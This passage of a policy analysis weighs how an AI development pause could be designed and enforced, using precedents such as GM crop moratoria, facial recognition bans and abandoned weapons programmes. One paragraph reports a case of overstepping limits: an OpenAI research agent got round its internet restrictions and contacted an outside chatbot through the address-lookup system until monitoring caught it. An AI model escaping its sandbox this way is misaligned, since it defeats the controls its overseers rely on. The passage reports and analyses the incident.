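| Workers and unions | Lost jobs | Limits on replacing staff, or a share of the profits |
| Parents and teachers | Children's use of chatbots | Age limits and school rules |
| Residents near data centres | Power bills, water and noise | Zoning rules and higher charges for companies |
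| People worried about catastrophe | Loss of control over AI | Little short of proven safeguards |

The coalition against GM crops was also mixed, with members who cared about food safety, wildlife, small farms or American power, but refusing to approve the crops gave all of them something they wanted. By contrast, most of AI's critics could get what they want from a law that doesn't restrict AI development, and they would then have less reason to keep supporting a pause.

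Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies and more voters. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre bill, only Sanders spoke at length about human extinction. Data centres are the target these groups come closest to sharing, but Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* notes that unions defend data centres and that the effects of data centres are local.

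Safety advocates may have no better option than this coalition. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that larger concerns will probably overshadow theirs in the coming years, so they will need partners. In the September poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. A bill that dealt with both might hold the coalition together, though it would also give companies more to oppose.

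### Three ways to end a pause

The people who must act to get what they want are at a disadvantage, as the supporters of California's body camera ban found when it expired. Legislators who design an AI pause can put that burden on either side:

| What ends the pause | Who judges | If nobody acts | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Legislators, if they vote on renewal | The pause ends | California's body camera ban |
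| A required study | Researchers, then legislators or a regulator | It depends on the wording | Baltimore; New York's schools |
| A capability or safety condition | A regulator, an outside auditor or the developers | The pause continues | The EU's halt on GM crops |

A fixed end date is the easiest end condition to write and requires no judgement about safety, but it relies on a guess about how long the safety work will take. If each six-month pause had an even chance of renewal, half would end after one term, whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

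The expiry of California's moratorium suggests that a fixed-date AI pause would be fragile. Like the police there, AI companies would still be lobbying when the date came, and they would have far more money at stake. They might not all oppose renewal, though. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of frontier companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A leading company may also like a rule that stops its rivals from overtaking it. If several large developers supported renewal, they could keep a pause going, as Swiss farmers helped to do with the GM moratorium.

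A required study would be harder to carry out for AI than for GM crops. Swiss and British researchers could plant GM crops in test fields while farmers were not growing them commercially, but a pause on AI development would prevent companies from building the systems whose dangers a study should measure. Researchers could still study existing models, which already do some of the things people fear, as the Hugging Face attack shows. But a method that controls today's models may fail on more capable ones, so legislators would have to decide how far to trust the results. The results might also fail to address voters' concerns, as the Swiss safety findings did, since a study of whether humans can control AI would do little for voters worried about jobs.

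Most proposals since 2023 therefore use a condition based on capability or safety. A capability condition limits what a model can do, or the computing power used to train it. Outsiders with access to the records can check that computing power fairly objectively. But a capability test can only be used to decide when a developer should stop. Somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to start again.

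In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training, testing and some uses of its most capable models while it checked new network controls, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). One of its research agents, while trying to identify a person from biographical clues, had got round internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within about 15 minutes. The safety condition OpenAI set itself was narrow. Engineers can test whether an agent can still get out by the same route, but they have no comparable test for whether a superintelligence would be safe.

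A pause can become permanent without anyone voting for a ban if the condition for ending it is vague or impossible to test, like the demand by seven European governments for proof that GM crops were harmless. The data-centre bill has this problem because its pause would last until a law ensures that AI is "safe and effective", and Transformer notes that the bill defines neither word.

Even a clear condition needs someone with the final authority to decide whether it has been met. The EU's scientists lacked that authority, because governments could ignore their opinions or add new demands. Developers know their models best but profit from passing their own tests. Auditors would be more independent if the government chose them. A regulator would be more independent still, but it would depend on developers for access and might struggle to hire enough experts.

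The law would also need a deadline for decisions, which the EU's rules lacked for the Commission's first step. A regulator that missed the deadline should not have to approve a dangerous system by default, but it could have to refuse in writing and give reasons that the company could challenge in court. The WTO panel took a similar view of the EU's undecided GM applications.

### How much a partial pause would stop

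The formula from the GM case multiplies the share of an activity that a halt covers by compliance, then by one minus the displacement rate. For AI, the activity could be the computing power that developers use to train advanced models. Nobody publishes a complete count of this by country. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. The figures below start from that estimate, but the compliance and displacement rates are assumptions:

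| Who pauses | Share covered | Compliance | Displacement rate | Net global reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 75% | 95% | 40% | 43% |
| The United States and its allies, with strict chip controls | 80% | 90% | 15% | 61% |
| The United States, its allies and China | 95% | 85% | 5% | 77% |

In the first row, training elsewhere would have to more than double, from 25% of the original world total to about 54%. That could not happen immediately, because data centres take years to build and the chips already in American data centres would stay there unless someone moved them. Displacement would probably start low and rise as manufacturers sent new chips to other countries. Similarly, BASF did not move its plant biotechnology headquarters out of Europe until 2012.

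The activity could also shift within the country. If a pause applied only to training above 10^25 operations, companies could train many models just below the limit, or use the spare chips to run existing models for longer on each task. The formula accounts for this shift only if it includes those activities.

### Chips, China and better algorithms

Chips make AI easier to contain than either of the earlier technologies. A farmer can grow more seed from a handful, and anyone can copy face-matching software, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a city, which makes it hard to hide. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so officials could build on existing controls.

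Some chips get past these controls, and the controls may become less useful. In spring 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro pleaded not guilty to charges of illegally diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China. By then, Chinese manufacturers had taken 41% of China's AI chip market and Nvidia's share had fallen to 55%, according to Transformer, which considers export controls "at best a stopgap" against development moving abroad. Chinese factories still need foreign equipment to match the best chips, so controls can delay China, but they may also give it more reason to build its own supply.

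Rivalry with China is also the main political argument against an American pause. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes AI as the technology most important to American economic and military competitiveness, and calls its unpopularity at home a strategic risk. Europe's moratorium on GM crops raised no comparable fear that countries growing them, such as Brazil, would gain military power.

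Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and a pause on training cannot recall the copies people already have. Users can also adapt those copies with much less computing power than it took to train the models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A pause could still stop bigger models from appearing, but only in countries that enforced it.

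Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on computing power. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the 39% of computing power still in use in the table's second row could achieve as much as the original total after about 11 months. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers find better algorithms partly by experimenting on large computers. Regulators could also lower a rule's threshold each year, but the rule would then cover more and more developers.

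A pause might also reduce development elsewhere. American soybean growers held back varieties that Europe had not approved because they wanted to keep selling there. If the countries that paused also refused to buy models above the limit, foreign developers would lose customers. Developers who rely on copying American models would also have fewer advances to copy. These effects would be much weaker for a government that wanted the technology for its army.

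### When one developer is enough

A city that bans facial recognition protects its residents from such searches by its own police even if neighboring cities allow it, but a halt meant to prevent a global catastrophe may protect nobody if one developer carries on. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying a worldwide halt, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

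The net reduction in the table is therefore a poor measure of safety. A 77% fall in training would be excellent if harm rose in proportion to training, as it roughly does with data centres' demand for electricity, but might achieve little if the remaining 23% included the most advanced developer's training.

The delay before anyone reaches a dangerous level is more relevant. Suppose the leading companies would reach it in *T* months without a pause, and the best developer outside the pause is *L* months behind them. If that developer then works at *v* times its previous speed:

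**Delay = (T + L) / v − T**

With *T* at 24 months and *L* at eight, an outsider that kept working at the same speed would reach that point eight months later than the leaders would have. If losing access to chips and American research halved its speed, the delay would be 40 months. If it gained researchers and chips from the countries that paused and worked 25% faster, the delay would be less than two months. The case for a pause by some countries depends heavily on whether it slows the outsiders. It also depends on what safety researchers could do with the extra time, and on whether the outsider would take fewer precautions than the companies that stopped.

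This objection applies much more to catastrophe than to AI's other harms. A school district can keep chatbots out of its classrooms even if every other district uses them, and a county can refuse a data centre that would strain its water supply. The city bans are a close precedent for measures like these.

### Other technologies that governments gave up

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI law and governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes more precedents among technologies with higher strategic stakes than most people would expect. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s the US military's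 research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments abandon a weapon before building it, because unbuilt weapons are easier to forget than those that exist. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Sometimes they are right, and in other cases governments stopped because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. But in a few cases, they seem to have stopped because of the risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure.

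Maas does not conclude that restraint would be easy for AI. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years, might never pay off and had no profitable uses along the way. Abandoning them was also easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage, and many companies develop it. Public opinion is the only one of these factors that has clearly moved in favour of restraint since 2022.

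A list of successes cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the failed attempts. The GM and facial recognition cases have the same weakness. Both had trigger events and allies in office, but losing campaigns may have had them too. A council member sponsored West Lafayette's proposed facial recognition ban, and it still failed twice. The 2023 letter followed the release of GPT-4 and had famous signatories, but it stopped nobody. To estimate how much trigger events and allies matter, researchers would need a sample of campaigns chosen without regard to their results. Maas is probably right that forgotten cases of restraint make people too pessimistic, but nobody has counted those cases or the forgotten failures, which could have the opposite effect.

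Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies spread by default. This is truer of technologies in general than of any one application. Europe kept most GM crops out of its fields, even as drug companies continued to use genetic engineering to make insulin. A halt to one dangerous kind of AI system would have several precedents, but a permanent halt to AI as a whole would have almost none.

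### Whether a pause could backfire

A halt can show rivals that a technology is worth having. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that fission could produce a weapon, and pressed Moscow harder to act. An AI pause would reveal much less, since every major government already knows that AI matters, but secret limits on publishing a particular discovery could still alert rivals to it.

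Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, warned in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could also slow safety research, since safety researchers learn by experimenting on capable models. OpenAI's September incident supports her point, because the company found the hole in its network when a capable agent used it. But researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and finding weaknesses when agents exploit them becomes more dangerous as models improve.

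Belrose also expected a sudden jump when a pause ended, because chips would keep accumulating. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers could use four times as much computing power after a two-year pause as before it. They might then skip the intermediate models that would have given some warning of trouble. No such jump followed the EU's halt on GM approvals, and the Commission approved only nine GM products in the first two years after it ended. But European shops did not want those products, whereas AI developers would have eager customers. Legislators could reduce the jump by limiting new data centres during the pause or by raising the permitted level of computing power in steps.

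A voluntary pause might also bind only the most careful companies and leave others to take the lead. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates. Some want to persuade developers to stop, while others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. The second strategy works only if outsiders can tell which company is the most responsible and that company keeps its promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment after less than three years.

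The history of recombinant DNA suggests that a voluntary halt works best if public rules follow quickly. The biologists' pause led to federal guidelines in June 1976. Cambridge, Massachusetts, then set up its own review board and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met twice a week that autumn, and scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments to residents. The rules Cambridge adopted in February 1977 were stricter than the federal ones, yet the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. An article in Issues in Science and Technology credits the public process with building the trust that made this possible, but also concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough. Cambridge also had two famous universities that companies wanted to be near, so another city with the same rules might have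 lost its laboratories.
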